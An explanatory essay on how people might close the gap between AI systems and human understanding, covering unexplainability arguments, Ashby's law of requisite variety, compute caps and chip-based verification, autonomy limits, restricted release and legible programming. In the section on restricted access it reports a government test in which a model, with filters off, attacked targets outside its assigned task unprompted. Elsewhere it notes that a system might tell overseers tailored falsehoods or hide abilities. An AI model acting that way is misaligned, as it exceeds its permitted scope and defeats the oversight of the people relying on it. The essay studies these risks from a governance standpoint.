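# Limiting Machines or Enhancing People When Machines Outgrow Human Understanding

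## Two ways to close the gap between machines and human understanding

People routinely rely on machines whose work they cannot follow in detail. Lenders use software to approve loans, and companies give artificial intelligence (AI) systems tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. The understanding gap is the difference between what such a machine does and what the people responsible for it can follow or check. Small gaps are common. Few drivers, for example, could explain how a gearbox works. A large gap matters when mistakes are serious and the people responsible can neither predict them nor recognise them afterwards.

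One way to close the gap is a capability limit, which deliberately restricts how powerful, general, autonomous or fast a machine may be. The other is to increase what people can understand. Human enhancement does this by changing a person's biology or connecting a device to the brain. Machine assistance, which uses software to help a person judge something, and training both work with the brain as it is. How well any of these methods works depends a good deal on why the machine is hard to understand.

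### Three kinds of gap

People most often attribute the gap to machines' intricate inner workings. Older "expert systems" applied rules that engineers had taken from human specialists, and both developers and users could read these rules. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large webs of simple units whose connections carry numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs improve. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) points out in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that a single decision may rest on billions of contributing factors. An engineer could in principle rewrite any such network as a huge decision tree of readable "if" statements, but this wouldn't make it any easier to understand.

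A machine with simple workings can still produce output that is hard to check. A chess program may do little more than try sequences of moves and score the resulting positions. A student can learn that method in an afternoon and still be unable to tell whether the program's queen sacrifice is brilliant or a blunder. If the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves, laying out the forced line proves it correct. Yampolskiy treats such a proof as the ideal form of explanation, but proofs can be arbitrarily long, and some are too long for any person to check.

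Other machines take only steps that a person could follow, given time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that even a machine with no more than human intelligence can outpace its supervisors, because they may work out how it performed a task only long after it has finished. Their criticism then comes too late to matter. Volume has the same effect as speed, since a reviewer who properly checks one page of computer code falls behind a system that writes a thousand.

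These gaps need different remedies. Slowing a chess program down gives spectators time to think, but they may still not know whether a sacrifice is sound. A person with a much better memory might be able to survey longer proofs but still be limited by their reading speed.

### Understanding, verifying and predicting

Understanding a system means knowing how it gets from input to output well enough to say what would change the result. Verifying is narrower because it only establishes that one output is right. Predicting means saying beforehand what the system will do.

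Prediction, understanding and verification can each exist without the others. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was a founder of cybernetics, the study of regulation and control in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) describes a radio owner who knows nothing about what is inside the radio but knows what the switch does. The owner can predict what the radio will do without understanding how it works. The chess student understands the program but can't predict its moves, since a student who could would play as well as the program. And anyone can verify a completed crossword without knowing how the solver found the words.

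For many purposes, verification is enough. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks what political theory implies about rule by a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every mental task. One theory Rost considers is the philosopher Joseph Raz's, which holds that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, the governed need not follow the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to assess its track record. People can do this with a weather forecaster because they see the next day whether it rained, but they can't with an adviser on a thirty-year pension reform because the results arrive after the decision is irreversible.

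When nobody can check a machine's answer, the natural fallback is to inspect how the machine produced it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Rost cautions that although they can now apply their methods to commercial models, these methods extract individual features and do not yet explain decisions.

### Can an explanation be both accurate and understandable?

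Yampolskiy argues that inspection has a limit that no technology will remove. His first claim, unexplainability, is that for certain decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. His second, incomprehensibility, is that no human can completely understand a 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. Making an explanation comprehensible may therefore make it inaccurate.

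His example is a mortgage application. Suppose a neural network uses 100 features of the applicant to approve or reject the application. An explanation that listed every feature and its weight would be accurate but useless to the applicant. The lender could name only the one or two most important features, but the others also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

The general argument borrows from the theory of data compression. Any decision follows from the model and its input data, which can be encoded together as a single number. A useful explanation has to be shorter than that full record while keeping everything relevant to the decision, so explaining is a form of lossless compression. No such method can shorten every record. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings (counting the empty one), so at least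 one of the eight has no shorter code of its own. According to this argument, some decisions therefore have no accurate explanation shorter than the whole model.

The counting argument correctly shows that some records resist compression, but it doesn't show which ones, so it can't fully support the conclusion. A trained network is not a random string, since its training data are full of regularities. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) recalls that the mathematician Claude Shannon calculated how many elements each relay, a type of electrical switch, would have to operate if a circuit were to realise every possible function of its inputs. The number was absurdly high, yet relays worked well in practice because the functions engineers wanted had hidden simplicities. The decisions people care about may have them too, but that needs to be tested by experiment.

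The argument is also imprecise about what an explanation must preserve, because it requires everything *relevant*, and relevance depends on who is asking. Suppose the pass mark for the mortgage is 600, the applicant scores 540, and rerunning the model without the applicant's credit-card debt gives 630. "You would have passed without the debt" is then short and exactly true, although it leaves out the other 99 features. Nobody has to understand the weights to establish it. But if the refusal came from small contributions spread evenly over all 100 features, no brief account of the causes would be right, and Yampolskiy's objection would stand.

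His other supporting arguments vary in strength. In one, he maps decisions onto mathematical conjectures and notes that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true conjectures have no proof. He concedes that the mapping need not preserve what the decision was about, so it is unclear whether any decision of practical interest is unprovable. He also argues that people are black boxes too, since they cannot say how they recognise a face, and patients with divided brain hemispheres invent reasons after the fact in experiments. He takes this as evidence that unexplainability is universal. The same evidence can equally support the view that imperfect explanations are good enough to rely on, since hospitals and courts rely every day on people who give them.

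The claims are narrower than the titles suggest. Yampolskiy accepts that simple systems in restricted domains, such as a program for tic-tac-toe, are fully explainable, and he places other systems on a spectrum. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he reasons that a solution there would cover the easier cases. An impossibility result for the worst case rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that explanations of a loan model or a coding assistant must fail.

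Yampolskiy's argument still holds in part, because people can rely on a simplified explanation only as far as someone can confirm that it is faithful. He notes that an advanced system could tailor a believable falsehood to its listener. In the mortgage case, the lender can check the explanation by rerunning the model. Where no such test exists, a person who cannot follow the accurate version cannot tell a fair simplification from a misleading one. Yampolskiy also considers and rejects limiting a system to decisions it can explain. The system would then pass over better decisions, which he regards as a possible safety problem in itself. This restriction is in effect a capability limit, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how much better the skipped decisions would have been.

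### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety formally expresses the choice between restricting machines and strengthening people. A regulator is anything that acts to hold a result steady against disturbances, as a thermostat does against draughts. The possible outcomes can be set out in a table with one row for each disturbance and one column for each response. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if a regulator never changes its response, each disturbance produces a different outcome.

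How few distinct outcomes can the regulator achieve? To keep getting the same one, it must move to a new column at every new row. Once it has used all the columns it has to reuse one, and a different outcome enters. With *r* rows and *c* columns, the number of outcomes therefore cannot be less than *r*/*c*. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

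Here V stands for variety, the number of distinct possibilities, measured in bits. One bit is a choice between two possibilities, two bits a choice among four, and four bits a choice among sixteen.

Suppose a machine can go wrong in 16 ways that each need a different correction, and its overseers have only four corrections. At least 16/4 = 4 different outcomes remain, or in bits, 4 − 2 = 2. If only one outcome is acceptable, the overseers will sometimes fail to reach it.

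| | Disturbances | Responses | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 (4 bits) | 4 (2 bits) | 4 (2 bits) |
| Restrict the machine | 4 (2 bits) | 4 (2 bits) | 1 (0 bits) |
| Strengthen the overseers | 16 (4 bits) | 16 (4 bits) | 1 (0 bits) |

A capability limit reduces the number of disturbances, while enhancement, assistance and training increase the number of responses. These changes are interchangeable in the formula and can be combined. For example, eight disturbances and eight responses also permit a single outcome. The options differ in what they cost and how long they take, but the law doesn't cover either.

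Ashby mentions two other options. The overseers can lower their standards and accept more outcomes, or they can discover that the disturbances are less varied than they looked. If the 16 faults are really four faults under different names, the four corrections may be enough. Tools that explain a machine's behaviour take the second approach, because they help people find order that already exists without changing the machine or the person.

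A person can also increase the number of responses without being cleverer. A water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day needs 36,500 one-bit corrections a year. If building a thermostat to make them takes 1,000 bits' worth of choices, the builder's effort goes about 36 times further than it would by hand. Ashby suggests that, in the same way, twenty men who could never adjust 2,000 rooms directly might manage them by maintaining 2,000 air conditioners. This formal case for machine assistance holds only if the men can keep the air conditioners under control. Experiments on assisted checking can test whether people can keep an AI assistant under control.

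Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns the number of responses a regulator has, so a thermostat can satisfy it without understanding anything. The proof also assumes that the regulator has full knowledge of the disturbance, but sixteen buttons are of little use to an operator who cannot tell which of 16 faults has occurred. Ashby shows that a regulator's capacity cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. One of his exercises concerns a general who faces ten divisions, each able to vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers each transmit 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. Together they transmit 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the enemy's ten million. In this example of the speed and volume gap, most information about the enemy's manoeuvres never reaches the general, however intelligent he is.

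The law can also make oversight look harder than it is. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term, K, for buffering, which covers disturbances that die away without any response. A bacterium copes with a complicated environment of foods and poisons using only two actions, moving more or moving less. People may likewise need to track only a small part of what a machine does. The law can't determine how small that part is, because it concerns arrangements in a table and isn't based on experiment.

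### Early proposals for amplifying intelligence

In the same year as his textbook, Ashby recommended enhancing people. "We have built a civilization beyond our understanding," he wrote in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*. He thought the usual reaction, to look for a genius, was hopeless because tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He compared it to the way Romans might have tried to breed stronger slaves for heavy work, when the real advance came from James Watt's steam engine. A modern workman commands perhaps ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, and an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

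Ashby proposed selection in two stages. He imagines hesitating between two plumbers, then telling his secretary to telephone one of them. His choice is one bit, while the secretary's choice of the right number out of 50,000 is 15.6 bits. A machine could extend this much further. His demonstration device, the homeostat, worked through a stock of about 300,000 random settings until its four needles came to rest at the centre, and Ashby had not foreseen which settings would succeed. The amplifier would therefore give people answers they could verify against a stated goal, but would not help them understand why the answers worked, so it would improve control and might well widen the understanding gap.

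Four years later, Wiener argued in *Science* that our understanding of machines should in general develop in step with their performance. Either response can satisfy this principle, since people can learn faster or slow the machines down.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computer scientist Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. One obstacle was delay. Licklider describes a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week receives an answer that took the computer 47 seconds to calculate. The computer was fast enough but the process around it was slow, so closer coupling between person and machine would help people think during the battle. The engineer Douglas Engelbart named the wider ambition in the title of his 1962 report,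 *Augmenting Human Intellect*. Later usage broadened the idea considerably. *Intelligence augmentation*, a reading list begun in the mid-1990s, includes Ashby's machines alongside memory training, early schooling, drugs and genetic tampering. The distinction between human enhancement and machine assistance matters because a tool can spread in months, whereas a genetic change has to wait for children to grow up.

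Some researchers have questioned whether either strategy can last. Karpathy (2023) notes in *Licklider 1960* that Licklider thought augmentation might be only a stage on the way to full automation, though one long enough to be worth thinking through. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control, by which he means confinement, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires, is at best a temporary safeguard against a superintelligence. His remark does not necessarily apply to legal limits such as compute caps, which restrict what people may build.

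How much time limits on machines could gain depends on how quickly machines improve. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the full series from 2019. In March 2026 METR changed its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%. In May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above that length are unreliable with METR's current tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute,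 May 2026) gives a slower doubling time of 4.2 months, for cyber tasks that systems complete 80% of the time. Even at that rate, the length of task grows about sevenfold in a year.

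## Limits on computing power, autonomy and generality

People cannot directly lower a machine's intelligence, so they have to limit its capability by restricting something they can measure or withhold. Proposals include limits on a system's memory and speed, the computation used for it, its freedom to act, its range of tasks, its data supply and access to the finished product.

### Human limits for machines

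Video game programmers have long handicapped computer-controlled enemies on purpose. An enemy could hit the player with every shot, so the programmer makes its first shot miss to show the player where the attack is coming from. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, recommend similar handicaps as a safety measure for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can. They call a machine "artificially stupid" at a task if its designers have deliberately limited it to human ability, and they would keep an AGI at or below the level of an average person.

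Limiting a machine to human-level computing power requires an estimate of what a brain can do. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with roughly 5,000 connections each, or 5 × 10¹⁴ connections in total. If each connection stores one bit, the brain holds somewhat less than 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes). For speed, Trazzi and Yampolskiy use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's figure of at most 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is the peak speed of about 100 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Both figures are rough, because neuroscientists don't know exactly how connections encode information. People have conscious access to very little of this capacity. They hold about seven items in working memory and need up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image.

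A machine that matched the upper estimates would hardly be limited, so the recommended limits are much lower. Working memory would hold only two or three pointers to items in long-term storage. The machine would also pause longer before more complicated choices, as people do. Long-term storage would stay below 10 gigabytes, because the compressed text of the English Wikipedia took up about 12 gigabytes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy reasoned that a machine with permanent access to all of it would be qualitatively superior to any person.

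The 10 GB figure is out of date, because a general-purpose language model now needs only about half that storage. Ten gigabytes is 80 billion bits, enough for 20 billion model weights at four bits each. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, released in 2025 with weights that anyone may download, has about 8 billion and fits into 4 or 5 GB at that level of compression. It can answer questions in many languages, write computer code and work through mathematics problems. People can still run it in 2026, so the limit permits at least this much capability today. Yet nobody would call it a superintelligence, even with a copy of Wikipedia stored beside it. A machine's ability depends more on how well it uses information than on how much it stores, and better training can improve that use without extra storage.

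Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that a machine with fewer operations per second than the brain might still think better than a person, because evolution did not necessarily give the brain the best possible algorithms. They admit that hardware limits can prevent a machine from being superhumanly fast but not from being qualitatively superintelligent. They therefore add software restrictions, including a ban on the machine rewriting its own code and a set of human biases. One of these, the planning fallacy, makes people too optimistic about their plans. It is supposed to undermine any attempt by the machine to seize power, but it would also undermine the plans its owner asked for.

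Trazzi and Yampolskiy also assume that a machine with only human intelligence could not talk people into removing its limits, although swindlers often persuade people to do foolish things. To imitate human limits exactly, a designer would have to specify which questions a person could answer in a given time, and they show that this is at least as hard as building a machine that can pass for a person in conversation. They concede that a general intelligence might not work at all under such heavy constraints.

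*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) contrasts artificial stupidity with "eternal creativity", which would enhance people and machines instead of restricting either. On this view, the important difference between minds is whether they can create and understand explanations. Humans already can, and technology could make up for their disadvantages in speed and memory. That claim about technology needs evidence from human enhancement, but Aliman and colleagues also raise a more immediate objection, that a ban does not stop malicious builders. Artificial stupidity is particularly open to this objection because designers have to choose to apply it, while compute caps are meant to bind designers who would choose otherwise.

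### How to count computation

A compute cap is a legal or technical limit on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train or run an AI system. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Regulators would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Regulators can estimate the number of operations beforehand, and more computation has generally produced more capable models.

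The basic way to count computation is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. An H100 chip performs up to 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so 16 of them perform up to about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. At full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Deciding which operations belong to a model is harder. A company might train a large model, use its answers to train a small one (distillation), and then report only the second step. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) would close this loophole by counting every computation that could have changed the model's output. The small model's total would then include the large model's training and any computation used to prepare data. The count stops where a person has significantly changed the input, and it leaves out discarded trial models. For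 a system in use, Aguirre measures the rate of computation, which is the number of operations that go into each new output divided by the time taken.

He proposes caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on training and 10²⁰ FLOP a second on running. The training cap was higher than the computation used to train any model at the time. The running cap is about the computing power of 100,000 H100s, or 1,000 times Bostrom's upper estimate for a brain. Such a cap might restrain a superintelligence, but it would do little about the speed and volume problems that people already have. A model that used 10¹² operations for each word could still write 100 million words a second.

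The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants a much tighter cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four of its researchers, contains a draft treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. By their count, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded this by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Since nobody can recall downloaded weights, the draft would instead ban further training of older models beyond 10²³ FLOP.

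A cap differs from a reporting threshold, which requires a developer to tell the authorities about a model but does not forbid it. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks, but may still build and sell it.

| Rule or proposal | Training computation | What happens above this level |
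|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve the training |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of older models |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on training |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification and risk assessment |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | Report to a regulator |
| US executive order of 2023 (since rescinded) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Registration |
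| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban on training |

### How inspectors could verify a cap

Software is easy to copy and hide, but the chips that train large models are expensive and come from very few suppliers. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the great majority of them. Aguirre would therefore build the controls into the chips.

Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages. No signal travels faster than light, so if a signed reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300 km away. A regulator could also license a chip to perform a fixed number of operations. The chip would then stop until it received a new licence, so the regulator could shut it down by withholding one. Other controls would limit the size of a cluster by letting each chip connect only to approved partners. Others would produce a signed record of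 the code, data and computation used in training.

Aguirre believes existing chips have the hardware for a first version of this system. Scher and colleagues are more cautious, because a treaty between rivals has to withstand secret cheating by governments. They cite an estimate that suitable mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and in November 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

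Their draft relies on physical inspection in the meantime. Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Anyone training a model with more than 10²² FLOP would have to give inspectors access to the code and data and get written approval for the run from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The size limit would also make the cap harder to evade, since the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

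Checks on training would still miss models that already exist. If one of these models could do catastrophic harm or take over much of AI research, Scher and colleagues accept that governments would also have to control how people run it. That would require more intrusive inspection.

### How a fixed cap erodes

A cap limits the number of operations, but researchers keep finding ways to get more from each one. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient every year, then after *t* years a given amount of computation can do what would take *g*ᵗ times as much today. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of *g* from 3 to 60.

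| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent computation after 3 years | After 5 years | Time until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 243 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 216 times | 7,776 times | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 778 million times | 1.1 years |

The last column shows the effect on the MIRI draft. Even at the slowest rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a model that the treaty bans today while staying below the level that triggers inspection. After five years, 16 chips would do the work that takes almost 3,900 today. To keep capability constant over that period, regulators would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

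The draft lets its technical director lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless it is approved by the treaty's executive council, where the United States and China would each have a veto. Lower thresholds also bring more computers under inspection. If the trend continued long enough, ordinary home computers would become powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

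Cheaper hardware adds to the problem because it makes a cap set in FLOP less expensive to evade, even though the cap itself does not loosen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this would cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about 900-fold in five years.

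These projections assume that the trend stays steady, which it may not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A regulator could plan for a threefold gain each year but would have little warning of another such jump.

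### Whether caps slow research

Supporters of caps can reasonably reply that researchers need computation to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If a cap made large experiments impossible, algorithms would improve more slowly and the cap would stay effective for longer than the table suggests.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines whether capping computing power would slow algorithmic progress in AI. It lists innovations in AI training, estimates how much computation went into developing each, and calculates what fraction would have been possible under various caps. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Caps that might have some effect are 10 to 100 times below the computation and hardware used to train leading models in 2025.

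This evidence could understate or overstate how much a cap would slow research. A simple count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a breakthrough, so a cap that blocked only a few innovations might still block the most valuable ones. But researchers who ran large experiments when computation was plentiful might have managed with smaller ones under a cap. The study's caps also apply to all the computation a developer may use in a period, or all the hardware it may own. A cap on each model, such as Aguirre's or MIRI's, would still let a laboratory run thousands of small experiments, so it should slow research less than the study's figures imply.

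Some improvements need little computation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a study of progress in large language models (LLMs), concludes that hardware controls are "no silver bullet". Its main example is DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the leading models despite restrictions on its developers' hardware. The example is weaker evidence against a strict cap than against export controls, because DeepSeek-V3 used three times as much computation as MIRI's draft would allow.

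Scher and colleagues accept that a cap on computation is not enough, so they would also restrict research. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods from an approved list. Governments would also ban research that advances general AI or makes the treaty harder to verify. They would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

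Without such restrictions, a cap can delay the arrival of a given level of ability by a few years under the slower estimates of progress, and by much less under the faster ones. Aguirre concedes that caps will become harder to maintain and less relevant. He defends them as a way to gain time, and relies on a second kind of limit for systems below the caps.

### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

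Aguirre argues that the worst dangers come from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. He calls a system autonomous if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the world, without much human oversight. A general system can do a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it to do, and an intelligent one matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, performs at expert level but does only one thing. He rates GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, as general but neither autonomous nor expert.

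Regulation would become stricter as a system combined more of these properties. A developer could train a system strong in one of them without asking anyone. Training a system strong in two would require registration, and releasing it would require independent audits and a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low). A system strong in all three would need official approval before training began. Anything above the compute caps would be illegal.

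New regulations take years, so Aguirre would begin with liability. Developers normally pay for harm only if they were at fault. For systems with all three properties, he would make developers, and every other company that shared responsibility for the system, pay regardless of fault. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could avoid the stricter rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive. This would give developers a financial reason to build safer systems even before a regulator existed.

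This approach depends on keeping the properties separate, but autonomy is easy to add. A general model that only answers questions becomes an agent when someone writes a short program that carries out its suggestions and returns the results to it. Aguirre acknowledges that strengthening one property tends to strengthen the others. To count as passive under his rules, a system must remain largely incapable of independent action even after modest changes, and few highly capable general models could meet that test.

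The leading systems may also have all three properties already. Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, managed 16-hour tasks half the time in METR's tests, which puts it at least close. In 2026 the proposal would therefore require approval for successors to existing products, which is harder to achieve politically than preventing a hypothetical machine from being built.

### What oracles and narrow tools could still do

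If regulators kept the three properties apart, two useful kinds of machine would remain. An oracle answers questions on many subjects but takes no action. A narrow tool may be far better than any person at one task, such as playing Go or recognising speech, but cannot do others. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the online version of a chapter from Aguirre's essay, argues that these would provide almost everything people want from AI. For example, biologists and chemists could use specialised tools to develop medicines faster, without a machine that replaces them.

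The chapter admits that cures for some diseases would take longer, which it calls "a real cost", but it doesn't estimate the delay. AlphaFold shows that a narrow tool can be very useful in science, but predicting protein shapes is a well-defined problem with plenty of data. AlphaFold's success is weaker evidence that narrow tools would help with research in which the hard part is deciding what to investigate. Aguirre's main answer to the problem of delay is that people can wait, since they could still build AGI later if they found a safe way to do it.

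Narrow tools and oracles also affect the understanding gap differently. A Go program can make moves that no spectator understands, but a mistake only loses the game. In terms of Ashby's law, its narrow range reduces the number of disturbances people have to counter, though its moves are no easier to understand. An oracle can answer questions about anything, and its answers can do great harm if people act on ones they can't verify. Removing its ability to act gives people time to check its answers but doesn't make them easier to check.

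Keep The Future Human suggests combining several limited components into a larger system that is general and capable as a whole, with people supervising the connections. The proposal is partly about building machines that people can understand. But a company under pressure to save time could automate the supervision, which makes the proposal weaker as a limit on capability.

### Withholding data

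Another approach is to limit what a machine can learn about people by denying it personal data. William Davidow, a former Intel executive, and the journalist Michael Malone proposed this in Scientific American's *Don't Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They worried about "algorithmic prisons", in which automated decisions quietly restrict a person's access to loans, jobs and housing. They preferred this approach to a right to an explanation, which they considered inadequate because AI systems change constantly.

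Individuals would own their data and keep it with a trusted company, much like valuables in a safe deposit box. A loan applicant could release the relevant records to the lender for that purpose only. The government would need a search warrant to see the data. In the mortgage example from the previous section, a lender might then see 10 features of an applicant instead of 100, which would make the decision easier to explain but perhaps less accurate.

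In Mind Matters' *At Scientific American*, the programmer Jonathan Bartlett replies that it is often unclear who owns data. A purchase involves both a customer and a shop, and he asks whether the customer may still publish a bad review if the shop may not sell its record of the transaction. He also thinks the real problem with algorithmic prisons is that people trust weak systems too much. If so, weakening the systems further could lead to worse decisions.

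Even if lawyers could settle the ownership question, this limit would mainly reduce the power of machines over individuals, because a system cannot manipulate or exclude people on the basis of facts it does not have. It would have much less effect on general ability, because a model can learn to write software or design molecules from published code and scientific papers, which contain few personal secrets.

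### Restricting who can use a system

Developers can also build a powerful system and limit who may use its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identifies it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Other customers received a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards over time.

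This restriction gives up very little compared with a compute cap, since most customers lose only one category of help and selected testers lose none. It also takes effect immediately and needs no treaty. But it works only while the developer controls the model's weights. Keep The Future Human points out that users can usually remove the safety measures once a company publishes the weights, so it proposes restricting the open release of powerful models.

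Restricted release also leaves the machine as capable as before. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that the model completed an attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs without being asked, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The result shows that the filters were holding back an ability the model would use unprompted. Because the attacks were simulated and the test deliberately removed a safeguard, it does not show how often the public version would behave this way.

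### Why a weaker agent can be easier to trust

Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, argues that a limit can make an agent more useful when others have to rely on it, although people usually assume that limits sacrifice usefulness for safety. A person who finds it very hard to break a promise can make commitments that someone who could easily break them cannot. People also trust one another partly because they are bad at hiding their feelings, and because someone who has been kind for five years would struggle to change character overnight. A machine that can lie smoothly or switch personalities at will does not give people these reasons to trust it.

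In her most practical example, a client may prefer a human accountant to an extremely capable AI system because the human cannot hack the client's accounts. The argument favours removing particular abilities that the job does not require, while keeping necessary ones such as arithmetic. This is more selective than a compute cap, which reduces good and bad abilities together.

Limiting generality is also harder to achieve, because current training does not produce abilities one at a time. A model that writes good accounting software has learned much of what it needs to attack such software. The client also needs a way to confirm that the ability is missing, and a capable system might conceal it. A filter that blocks hacking requests gives the client less assurance than real inability would, because the filter can fail or someone can switch it off.

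## Building machines that people can follow

The limits described so far make a machine weaker, slower or less widely available. Developers can instead limit how complicated it is and otherwise make it as strong as they can. Their aim is legibility, which is how easily a person can follow and check a machine's reasoning or output. If a legible loan model predicted defaults as well as an opaque one, lenders could close much of the understanding gap without losing accuracy. How often a legible machine can match an opaque one depends on the kind of machine. Developers have the longest experience with legibility in ordinary computer programs.

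### Structured programming

In *The Humble Programmer* (1972), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that better computers had made programming harder. Machines had become more than a thousand times more powerful, people's ambitions had grown in proportion, and programmers could not keep up. At a 1968 conference in Garmisch, the profession openly admitted for the first time that it faced a "software crisis".

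Dijkstra's remedy was to write only "intellectually manageable" programs. Two programs can do the same job, yet one can be much easier for a person to follow. A programming language can enforce some of the rules that keep a program manageable, such as a ban on the *goto* statement, which makes the computer jump to another point in the program. If a program is full of these jumps, someone reading line 200 has to work out every way the computer could have got there. Structured programming largely replaces jumps with steps in a fixed order, choices between branches, and loops that repeat a step.

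Other rules depend on the programmer's discipline. Dijkstra wanted programmers to prove that every loop they wrote would stop, and to state what stays true each time it repeats. Take a loop that adds up a list of prices. The running total always equals the sum of the prices read so far, and the loop must stop because each pass leaves one fewer price to read. These two facts prove that the loop works for a list of any length. Testing can't prove this, because tests can reveal bugs but can't show that none remain. Dijkstra therefore advised programmers to plan the proof first and write the program to fit it.

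Dijkstra also thought that the effort of understanding a program would grow only in proportion to its length if programmers divided the work into parts that a reader could understand separately. A program ten times as long would then take ten times the effort. He rejected the common belief that effort grows with the square of the length, which would make it 100 times. His only evidence was that experience had not yet proved him wrong.

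Programmers had to give up the clever tricks they had used to squeeze programs into small, slow machines. Dijkstra thought they would lose little, since manageable programs exist for any problem a computer can solve. He once gave experienced volunteers a programming exercise, and none found the obvious solution. Their solutions were harder to understand and less efficient than the obvious one. He reports no measurements, so the anecdote can't settle how much efficiency programmers generally lose by writing legible programs.

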